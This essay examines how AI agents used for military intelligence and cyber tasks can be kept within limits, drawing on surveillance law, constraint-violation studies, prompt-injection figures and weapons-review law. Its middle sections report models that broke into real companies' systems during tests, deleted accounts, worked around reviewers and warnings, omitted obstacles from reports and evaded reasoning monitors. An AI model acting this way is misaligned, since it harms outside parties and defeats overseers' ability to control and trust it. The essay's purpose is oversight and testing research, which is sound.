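Intelligence agencies already carry out open-ended collection under written legal limits. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 permits bulk collection. These laws regulate tasks about as vague as "map the enemy's fuel supply", though they do little to protect an enemy brigade or its suppliers in wartime.

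In the United States, a significant purpose of collection under Section 702 must be to gather foreign intelligence. Agencies need a selection term, such as a particular email address or telephone number, and generally have to delete material that has gone unreviewed for five years. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time. In Britain, analysts may examine bulk material only for operational purposes listed in the warrant. A judicial commissioner normally has to approve the warrant before it takes effect, and it lapses after six months unless renewed.

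Such limits can allow more than their wording suggests. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and required agencies to use a specific selection term. This restricted where collection started but did much less to restrict its size, because agencies could still obtain the records of everyone in contact with a target and of everyone in contact with those people. In 2017 they collected about 534 million records, including duplicates, from only 40 targets, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

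The FBI's experience shows how much the design of a search tool matters. FBI staff may search Section 702 data only when they reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. For years their search tool included those data by default, and staff made many improper searches. In 2021 the FBI changed the tool so that staff had to opt in to searching the data, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the following year, according to the same office. A few very large batches in 2021 explain part of the drop, but the default setting probably mattered a lot, because the basic rule had not changed.

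These limits work when they produce records that an outsider can inspect. A judge can read a list of selection terms, an auditor can sample searches, and a court can refuse to renew a programme whose records show abuse. Without those records, the wording of the purpose matters less, because almost any search can be described as useful for intelligence.

An agent would remove some of what the outsider inspects. It can read a whole archive and report who seems to be supplying the brigade, without a selection term for a judge to approve. It can also make far more searches than an auditor can follow. If it made 3,000 an hour all day, an auditor who sampled one in 1,000 would still have 72 to read each day. Deletion also becomes harder, because an agent's notes can outlast the intercepted messages they were based on. A claim about a haulier could then remain after the evidence needed to challenge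 it had been deleted.

Agents could make other parts of the system easier to run. Analysts find it tedious to write a reason for every search. An agent can do so easily, although its stated reason may not be what led to the search. Software can delete every note derived from an expired message if it recorded the link when the agent wrote the note. A command could also make the agent name a person, site or unit before each search and block any broader search. That would restore the selection term, but the agent could miss a supplier nobody had thought to name.

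## Whether agents keep to the limits they are given

When an officer tells the fuel agent in words to stay out of civilian networks, only the model's compliance keeps it out. Developers and researchers have measured how often models comply, mostly in simulated offices, software projects and hacking exercises. Compliance varies widely between models and also depends on how hard the task is and how recently the model was reminded of the limit.

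### Pressure to reach a result

An agent's limits are tested hardest when keeping to them would prevent a result someone has asked for. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) places 12 models in this situation, using two versions of each scenario. In the mandated version, the instructions require a certain result. In the incentivised version, the agent is only under pressure from a performance measure, so if it breaks an ethical, legal or safety constraint, it does so without being told to. For the fuel agent, the mandated version might be an order to find 60 sites by noon, and the incentivised version might be a remark that headquarters ranks agents by the number of sites they find.

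The models violated constraints in 0.0% to 62.8% of cases, and most did so in at least 25%. In many cases, a model later judged its own actions unethical. Ignorance of the rule does not explain these violations, so clearer wording would probably not prevent them. The 0.0% rate is encouraging because it shows that a model can do the work under pressure without breaking the rules, at least in these scenarios.

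### Limits that fade during a long run

An agent may follow an instruction at first and depart from it later. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) tested for this drift by giving agents a goal in their standing instructions and then exposing them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree. As the working text grew, the models became more likely to continue patterns from earlier in it, and drift increased with this tendency.

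Those models are now old, but Anthropic found a related effect in Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, while investigating several security incidents. Researchers replayed a run in which the model had been attacking outside systems, and inserted a message limiting the scope to the hosts, services and accounts named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing in the working text, in 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, and in 40% when three turns did. The model never stopped in replays without the message.

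The message was still in the text after three turns, so the model could still read it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already begun. The replays started in the middle of an attack, so the model may be more likely to obey a limit it receives before it has done anything wrong. An orchestrator could also repeat the limit before every call to the model, although even a fresh reminder failed in one replay out of ten.

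### Instructions planted by outsiders

Current models still sometimes obey instructions planted in material they retrieve, an attack known as prompt injection. The AI security testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 27.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 8.5% against the newer GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

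An enemy who knows which reports an agent reads could make far more than 15 attempts. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an 8.5% chance of success over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 45%. The true figure is probably lower, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others and attacks on the easy ones succeed early.

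Agents may also find instructions that other agents have left. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board. Messages on the board encouraged the models to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of samples. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of samples but never followed them.

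### Whether newer models do better

OpenAI also tested how the two models respond to restrictions that nobody is trying to subvert. It ran these tests without the safeguards it normally uses with its models.

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has just refused a command | Retrying it or getting round the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
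| The system shows a warning, such as "access denied" | Looking for another way to do the same thing | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise has a shortcut outside the assigned target | A substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | An unauthorised payment, a data leak or similar harm | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same office work, with a written policy on when to ask the user | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

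In the hacking exercise, OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer in the software that ran the test. The limit was implicit, since a well-behaved agent should recognise that attacking the test is not part of the job. Every office task could be finished safely.

Stating the limits in a written policy cut Sol's failure rate by more than half. Astra's rate barely changed because training had already removed most of the failures. The policy did reduce Astra's unauthorised payments from 6.8% to 4.3%, so written instructions still help with particular actions.

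Progress from one model to the next has not been steady. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though still rarely. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks but more often failed to mention known obstacles when it reported on its work. If the fuel agent could not open one of its archives and left this out of its report, the intelligence officer would receive a map that looks complete but lacks that archive's data.

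In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from its employees' work, which resemble ordinary use more closely than a staged temptation does. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Astra disclosing less rather than behaving better. That explanation fits the drop in the hacking exercise less well,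 because an attack on the test software is visible whatever the model writes. But Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

### Hacking exercises that reached real systems

In 2026 several agents broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the first three cases involving its models, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours without human intervention.

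The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access but did not specify which systems were in scope. The only limit on where a model could go was supposed to be enforced by isolating the test environment from the internet. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, left a connection open, so this limit was missing from the start.

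"No internet access" described the isolation and did not forbid anything. Without the isolation, the description was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat every real system they reached as part of the exercise.

| Model | How it came to look elsewhere | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach its target through a public software repository | Published a harmful package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
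| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Entered a system belonging to an unrelated organisation | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It failed against its target and found a real company with nearly the same name | Copied user records and, in one run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
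| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Entered an outside machine and read one person's data | It used up its computing budget |

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise as soon as its target became unreachable, and seven more times later. The command for giving up did not work because of another configuration error. A command for stopping safely needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

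Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

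Agents can also behave this way when their internet connection is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### What Anthropic concluded about the models' reasoning

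In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even where this could cause harm.

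The evidence of bias is clearest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received from the systems it contacted, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems, but during the run the model's reasoning had clearly labelled only about 1% of them as real. At one point it noted that uploading the package to the real repository would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the repository was simulated.

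Researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in almost 90% of answers shortly after committing to its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package.

Stronger signs that the systems were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from using its original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

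Opus 4.7 failed differently. When asked whether its target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time, but it also stated 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it answered in every case that it had none. In replays of the unmodified run, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered this to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator lowered it to zero. The original run had no stated limit, and one would probably have prevented the incident.

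When researchers replayed the run from the point where the research model had decided to stop, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original decision was less encouraging than it had looked in July. When they told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, in every replay it gave up within four turns of losing its target. A command could add a sentence like this to any agent's instructions with almost no effort.

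Anthropic was examining its own products, and its findings rest on a few runs and on other models' grading of the answers. METR is carrying out an independent investigation. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted, but the company still trusts that reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions more than the replays, whose results are sensitive to how researchers set them up.

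Newer Claude models did better in a simulated version of the exercise, but again they did not improve steadily. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the later Opus 5 and 33% for the later Mythos 5.1. The older Opus 4.6, however, did so in only 21%.

A training decision partly explains this. Anthropic had prepared exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. Such a choice can affect how well a model keeps to its limits, but an armed force that buys the model would not normally learn of it.

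### Five ways a limit can fail

These cases and experiments include five kinds of failure, and an enforced limit does not help equally with all of them.

| What happened to the limit | Example | Would an enforced limit have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread it | Opus 4.7 assumed that any company it could reach was in scope | Yes, a list of permitted destinations would have |
| The agent stopped following it as the run went on | Mythos 5 continued three turns after a reminder | Yes, if software can check the limit |
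| The agent overrode it to reach the goal | GPT-5.6 Sol looked for ways round warnings | Usually, unless the agent can defeat the mechanism |
| An outsider changed it | Planted text redirected an agent | Partly, since software can block forbidden actions but not false information |
| It was never in force | The isolation of Anthropic's exercises was missing | Only if a second limit did not depend on the first |

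The categories overlap. Mythos 5 misread its surroundings, but always in ways that favoured the goal, so its case belongs as much under overriding as under misreading.

Sahoo describes a particularly hard-to-notice form of overriding, in which an agent formally accepts a correction but fits it into its existing plan. Sahoo would measure this by dividing the change in behaviour after a correction by the change the commander intended. In an invented scenario, a commander tells drones to ignore a false target, and one drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, which gives a ratio of 0.4. A software limit, such as one that bars the drone from the area, would not depend on the drone accepting the correction.

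Some enforced limits also rely on a model's judgement, and these had mixed results when Anthropic later applied them to the incidents. The automatic reviewer in its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The reviewer's instructions allowed attacks that belong to such exercises, and the research model's run resembled a normal one unusually closely.

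A different monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. This monitor too had accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A command that uses one model to check another may therefore do better to withhold the checked model's reasoning in at least one of the checks.

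A limit that was never in force needs a different remedy, because another rule of the same kind may be missing too. Anthropic concluded that someone should have validated every route to the internet before the exercises began, and that live monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. For the fuel agent, a simple program could try to reach a forbidden address before each run and cancel the run if it gets through.

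### From civilian tests to military use

None of these experiments gave an agent a military task, and some differences between the tests and military use suggest that armed forces could see better results. Military orders usually specify what is in scope, while the prompts in Anthropic's exercises did not. OpenAI and Anthropic also designed many of their tests to provoke failures and ran them without the usual safeguards, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday work.

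Other differences are less reassuring. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack. The agents planned for ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's platform for offensive missions, would be given that instruction. Anthropic also found that the filters on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. They would have done so near the start, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. A command that wanted to attack an enemy's network would therefore have to switch the filters off and find another way to protect everyone else's networks.

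A model that recognises a test can also distort its results in either direction. It may behave better because it is being evaluated, so the test would understate the danger. Yet in Anthropic's simulated exercise, every run with severe harm included reasoning that the situation was in some way fake. That reasoning was correct, so the results may overstate the harm the same models would do to systems they recognised as real. Nobody can tell whether to adjust the measured rate up or down without knowing which effect is larger.

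Agents that confuse simulations with reality are also a practical danger for armed forces, which rehearse constantly. US Army Cyber Command trains its agents in an isolated environment before moving them to the live network. Anthropic thinks its models may tend to conclude that they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. An agent with this tendency could treat a real hospital's network as part of an exercise.

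A military command could have its software tell the model before every call that the systems are real, since an explicit statement worked best on Mythos 5. But an enemy could plant a notice in a captured document or on a server saying that an exercise is under way. The agent would then have to trust the command's statement over the enemy's, which again depends on how well it resists planted text.

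## What can be specified and tested before use

Design-stage control depends on specifying a limit and showing that it holds. For example, an engineer can test a munition's timer on a bench a thousand times before anyone launches the weapon. Limits on a language-model agent are harder both to specify and to test. Developers of self-driving cars already face a similar difficulty, since nobody can list every situation that a car will meet on the road.

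### From the operational design domain to the mission envelope

Car developers declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. A developer might declare motorways, dry weather, daylight and speeds up to 100 km/h, and list the skills the car needs there, such as merging into traffic. Testers draw scenarios from the declared conditions and report how much of the domain they have covered. They don't have to test this car on a snowy mountain road, because it may not be used there.

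Richard and colleagues propose a counterpart for military agents called the mission envelope, a declaration of the role, conditions and permitted behaviour for which an agent is tested and trusted. A hypothetical envelope for the fuel agent shows how far the comparison holds.

| | Self-driving car | Fuel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Drive between motorway junctions | Advise the intelligence section |
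| Setting | Motorways | 14 listed sources on the northern sector |
| Conditions | Dry weather, daylight | Working data link, images less than 14 days old |
| Limits | Up to 100 km/h | 60 actions between reviews, seven days in all |
| Opponent | None | A brigade that hides its fuel and plants false reports |

Most of the difficulty is in the last row. Richard and colleagues point out that developers can specify road types, weather and speeds for an automated car fairly easily in advance, while a contested military setting is hard to describe this way. An enemy who learns that testers tried the agent only on road tankers has a reason to move fuel by river, whereas the weather does not change in response to how a car was tested. A car's sensors can also usually detect snow, so the car can hand over to the driver or pull in, but a good forgery gives the agent no sign that it is outside the conditions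 specified for it.

A command can still declare the parts of the envelope that it controls, such as sources, tools, accounts and running time. For the rest, it can write down assumptions, such as that the enemy controls no more than one of the 14 sources, and withdraw the agent if intelligence shows that an assumption is false. Richard and colleagues suggest adapting software that regulated civilian industries use to derive test scenarios, including hostile ones, from a declared envelope. Such software would cover more cases than a tester could think of, but it would still depend on what somebody had declared.

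### Eight assumptions behind ordinary testing

The envelope comes from a wider study by Richard and colleagues. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen experts. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test, identified eight assumptions, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

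| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test an example of each | Two similar tasks can lead to very different sequences of actions |
| They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses what to read |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | The agent may gain tools and sub-agents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small early differences grow |
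| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored notes change behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as conditions change |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents act on text from other agents that no tester supplied |
| A person can supervise and step in | The agent's pace determines how much the person must check |

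Testers normally support a decision to field a system with an assurance case, which combines claims about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. Richard and colleagues find the problem in the argument. A command may make a sensible claim and have thousands of test results, yet have no good reason to think the system will behave the same way next month as it did in those tests. In one of their scenarios, two staffs give a planning system the same problem and receive different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake. Grading one plan reveals little about the system, because testers also need to know how much its plans vary.

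Some experimental evidence suggests that testing agents separately can miss risks that arise when they are combined. In a 2024 experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The models were not arranged as a military system, but the result shows why certifying each sub-agent is weak evidence that the group is safe.

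Richard and colleagues did not test any agents themselves, but inferred most of the strain from the properties of agents and published descriptions of test methods. Classified programmes may already handle some of these problems, and experienced testers do useful things that aren't in any manual. The study therefore supports a conclusion about the public record, which is all that outsiders can use to judge official promises of rigorous testing.

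### Narrower claims that testers might support

The public record does not support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for planning". Richard and colleagues list ten narrower claims that they think testers could support as methods mature.

Three conditions concern specification: the command trusts the agent only within defined limits, testers can recognise a bad sequence of actions even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks the most consequential actions before they happen. Three more concern stability: testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause, and get a correction in time to everything it affects. The last four apply to groups of agents. Testers would have to establish confidence in the group as a whole, inspect what passes between its members, trace failures to their origin, and detect abilities or goals that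 appear only in the group.

The review makes no claim about supervision because the evidence would have to come from studies of human operators, which it did not cover. Richard and colleagues conclude that the official promise of human oversight currently rests on an operator being present, not on evidence that oversight happens.

Evaluators judge an agent's whole sequence of actions to catch cases where it reaches a correct answer by forbidden means. People can review only a limited number of records of these actions, so developers use language models as judges. None of the models tested on the first expert-annotated benchmark for such judges did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to pick out runs for closer study, but not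 to certify a system.

Software checks have firmer support because a verifier can sometimes prove that they work. For example, an engineer can write the rule that the agent may only send messages to addresses on the list as a condition on the firewall's program. A verifier can then show that the condition holds for every message the model could produce, including those no tester thought of.

The mission "Map the fuel supply network supporting the enemy brigade" contains no such condition. A command could replace "supporting" with a count of delivery records, but the proof would then be about delivery records. Richard and colleagues would therefore apply proof to the envelope rather than the mission. A proof about the envelope also holds if the agent reads a hostile document, as long as the firewall runs as the verifier assumed and nothing bypasses it. A command has to rely on tests for the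 agent's behaviour inside the envelope.

### What 3,000 clean missions show

Suppose testers run the fuel agent on 3,000 simulated missions, and it never breaches its envelope. If the true chance of a breach is *p* per mission and the missions are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

If an agent completes 3,000 test missions without a breach, testers can say with 95% confidence that its breach rate is below about 0.1%, or one mission in 1,000. This bound is approximately three divided by the number of clean missions. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests cannot show it. If it were 0.1%, a command that ran 100 missions a day would have a breach about every ten days. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean missions.

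The figure depends heavily on how the testers chose the missions. If they ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent tends to do the same thing each time it meets a given scenario, the test provides closer to 30 observations than 3,000. The same formula then gives an upper bound of about 9.5%. If the judge checking the runs misses half of all breaches, the original bound doubles to 0.2%.

Even with independent missions and a judge that makes no errors, the bound applies only to missions like those sampled. Suppose 5% of real missions are of a kind the testers never included, and the agent breaches its envelope in one in ten of them. Those missions alone add 0.5 percentage points to the overall breach rate, five times the supposed maximum. Another 10,000 tests drawn from the same mix of missions as before would not reveal the problem.

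An enemy makes this worse by choosing the cases the agent faces. Suppose one intercepted report in 10,000 contains, by chance, wording that makes the agent log in somewhere forbidden. If each of the 3,000 test missions used one randomly chosen report, there would be only a 26% chance that any of them included the wording. An enemy who discovers it can send it every morning. Testers should search for such wording deliberately, but they cannot calculate a wartime breach rate from a search that finds none.

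The count also treats a stray search and the deletion of a hospital's records as one breach each. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it. The tests are still useful, because the command would have learned something important from a single breach, and 3,000 clean runs rule out an agent that often strays on ordinary work.

### Test evidence with an expiry date

Testers usually repeat their tests when the software changes. The fuel agent's stored notes can change its behavior without a software change, so Richard and colleagues want defined conditions under which test evidence expires. They also want a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. People would then have to keep deciding whether to field the agent.

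A command could borrow from aviation and nuclear power and reopen approval when a system's behaviour changes, whether or not anyone has altered it. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices agree a limited range of modifications in advance, and a command could treat small updates to an agent in the same way. Adding an agent to a group would reopen the approval of the whole group.

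For the fuel agent, the 3,000 results might expire after 90 days, or earlier if the command installs a new model or connects a new tool. To detect undeclared changes, testers could keep an unchanged copy of the certified agent and regularly run it on a sample of the inputs that the agent in service receives. If the copy labels a haulier's yard "civilian" and the agent in service labels it "brigade fuel site", the notes that the agent in service has accumulated are a likely cause. But two runs of the same agent can differ by chance, so the testers must first measure how often the copy gives different answers to the same input.

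Nobody knows how large a change should cancel the old evidence. Richard and colleagues call this calibration problem the primary unresolved issue. Some monitors keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour and can miss a slow drift. Evidence may also expire in the middle of an offensive, when the commander most wants the agent and has no time for 3,000 more missions. Unless somebody outside the commander's staff has to approve an extension, the expiry date will probably be pushed back.

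### The ICRC's case for prohibition

The ICRC calls for a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, based on the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what an autonomous weapon will do, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing". The concern is greater for weapons that learn, since they may start applying force in new circumstances after an attack has begun.

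The ICRC is also sceptical of predictions that consist only of probabilities. Its example is a swarm whose members interact in unexpected ways, so that people can forecast its performance only as a distribution tied to anticipated inputs. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a weapon. The result of the 3,000 missions is a forecast of this kind.

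Armies already rely on probabilities when they fire artillery, since a gunner knows only roughly where a shell will land. But a shell's scatter stays much the same from day to day, and the enemy cannot widen it by writing a misleading report. A commander needs some assurance that probabilities still apply months after they were measured, and this is the hardest thing to provide for an agent.

A ban's scope would depend heavily on its wording. The ICRC's legal analysis refers to a system's output, while the treaty rule it recommends refers to a weapon's effects. Nobody can predict which searches a language model will request, so a strict test of outputs could exclude almost any weapon controlled by one. A test of effects could allow a model whose choices are unpredictable if engineers have proved a mechanism that confines its possible effects. The ICRC asks for effects that people can "sufficiently"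 predict but gives no threshold. Its proposal applies only to autonomous weapons, and the paper expressly excludes decision-support systems, so the ban would not cover most planning and intelligence agents.

### Sahoo's control score

Sahoo proposes continuing to measure control while the agent is in use, because tests before use cannot detect a later decline. An agent may follow corrections almost perfectly during certification, then mostly ignore them after hours of contaminated data. Sahoo's framework calculates a Control Quality Score from six components, each between 0 and 1.

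| Component | How software would calculate it | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Agreement between what operators meant and what the agent took them to mean | 0.7 |
| Correction | Change in behaviour after an order, compared with the change intended | 0.6 |
| Belief | 1 minus the scaled largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | Share of the irreversibility budget still unspent | 0.3 |
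| Contact | 1 minus the scaled time since the last confirmed checkpoint | 0.5 |
| Group | Share of agents that respond properly and follow their orders | 0.7 |

The overall score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, operators check more often, and below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, a person has to authorise each action, and below 0.2 the agent enters its safe state. Software outside the agent imposes these restrictions. The software also tests whether the agent still obeys by occasionally sending probes, which are small, harmless corrections that the agent should be unable to tell from ordinary orders.

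In Sahoo's invented drone mission, the score starts at 0.92 and drops to 0.64 when an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data. When one drone only partly obeys the order to ignore the false target, the score falls to 0.58, which triggers the limit to reversible actions. The commander then resets the beliefs that this drone drew from the false data, and by minute 45 the score is back at 0.86. If the score were the average of its six components instead of the lowest, it would have been 0.78 at the worst moment, and the drones would have been free to continue.

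The same choice also makes the score fall below 0.6 as soon as an agent has used more than 40% of its budget, because the unspent budget is one of the components. A drone with an irreversibility budget of 5 would therefore lose permission for irreversible actions after spending about 2, even if everything was going to plan. The scenario also calculates the correction component inconsistently. At the start, this component equals the raw ratio of actual to intended change. For the drone that made only 40% of the ordered change, Sahoo first divides the ratio by a target of 0.6, which gives 0.67 and keeps the component above its own alert level. The raw ratio would have lowered the overall score to 0.40.

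Some components would be hard to measure in a real headquarters. Scoring interpretation requires someone to record what an order was supposed to mean, and an officer who types a new task at midnight will rarely do so. The belief component is scored on agreement, so an officer who has no independent information and trusts the fuel map would produce a perfect score.

Sahoo acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the six measures against real agents or tested how much work they would create for operators. Until somebody does, the score is better regarded as a proposed way to measure control than as an actual measurement of it. An enemy could also attack the score by feeding in odd data, which might lower it far enough to make healthy agents restrict themselves. Sahoo calls this "denial of governance". The proposed defences are to hide the thresholds and vary them at random within approved ranges.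 Even a working version would need people to choose its thresholds and safe state before the mission, so it would add to design-stage work rather than replace it.

### Whether the duty to review weapons covers agents

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires parties to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Whether this duty covers an agent depends on what those words include.

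Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that Article 36 reviews extend well beyond munitions. A weapon is an instrument for conducting attacks. A means of warfare can be equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan therefore includes Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings as targets, although humans make the final decision. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

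Cyber agents that damage physical equipment would count as weapons under this approach. Agents that only delete data or disable a system would also count for states that regard those acts as attacks. An intelligence agent would need a review if its work feeds into targeting. A planning agent that recommends strikes would probably need one too, while an agent that schedules meal deliveries would not.

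The fuel agent can cross this line without any change to its software. On Monday the officer uses the map to estimate how long the brigade can keep moving, and on Tuesday a colleague uses it to nominate targets. SIPRI (2025) describes a similar problem with the American Patriot air-defence system. In one mode an operator decides whether to fire, and in another the system engages by itself. A system's category may depend more on how people configure and use it than on its built-in properties.

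Buchan thinks a material change requires a new review, such as when software that defends a state's own network is modified to pursue attackers into the attackers' own networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one. By the same reasoning, connecting the fuel map to a targeting system should trigger a review, even if the only technical change is a new name on the list of recipients. The ICRC also requires a new review when learning changes how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets. Buchan rejects the view of some states and scholars that reviewers must examine AI continuously throughout its life. Reviewing only after material changes saves reviewers a great deal of work, but it relies on somebody noticing that an agent's behaviour has changed.

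In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja argue that states should ask whether international law regulates any of a system's functions, rather than dwell on whether the system is a "means of warfare". This approach suits agents, whose functions vary with the task. They also point out that AI systems need frequent updates, so buying one is more like buying a service than equipment, and that the supplier may hold much of the test data. Contracts and trade secrets can keep that data from reviewers.

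More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, and most results stay secret. The United States, which is developing many of the agents discussed here, has not joined. Its policy is to review weapons and weapon systems, but not means of warfare more generally. It might therefore review ECHOTRIBBLE's agents, which would neutralise enemy systems, but not a planning agent.

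A good test record will not be enough by itself for reviewers who do examine an agent. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation of why a system complied, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". He expects reviewers who remain unsatisfied to impose conditions, such as defensive use only, a stable and predictable environment, or direct human control. These conditions resemble a mission envelope, and a review could approve the envelope instead of trying to approve everything an agent might do.

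Someone would still have to compare each new task with what was approved. Buchan notes that even a commander in the field can conduct a review with a legal adviser, but he doubts that they would always have the technical knowledge to review AI. It might work for a central body to review the model, tools and enforced limits together, and for the adviser in the field to decide only whether a new instruction falls within what that body approved.
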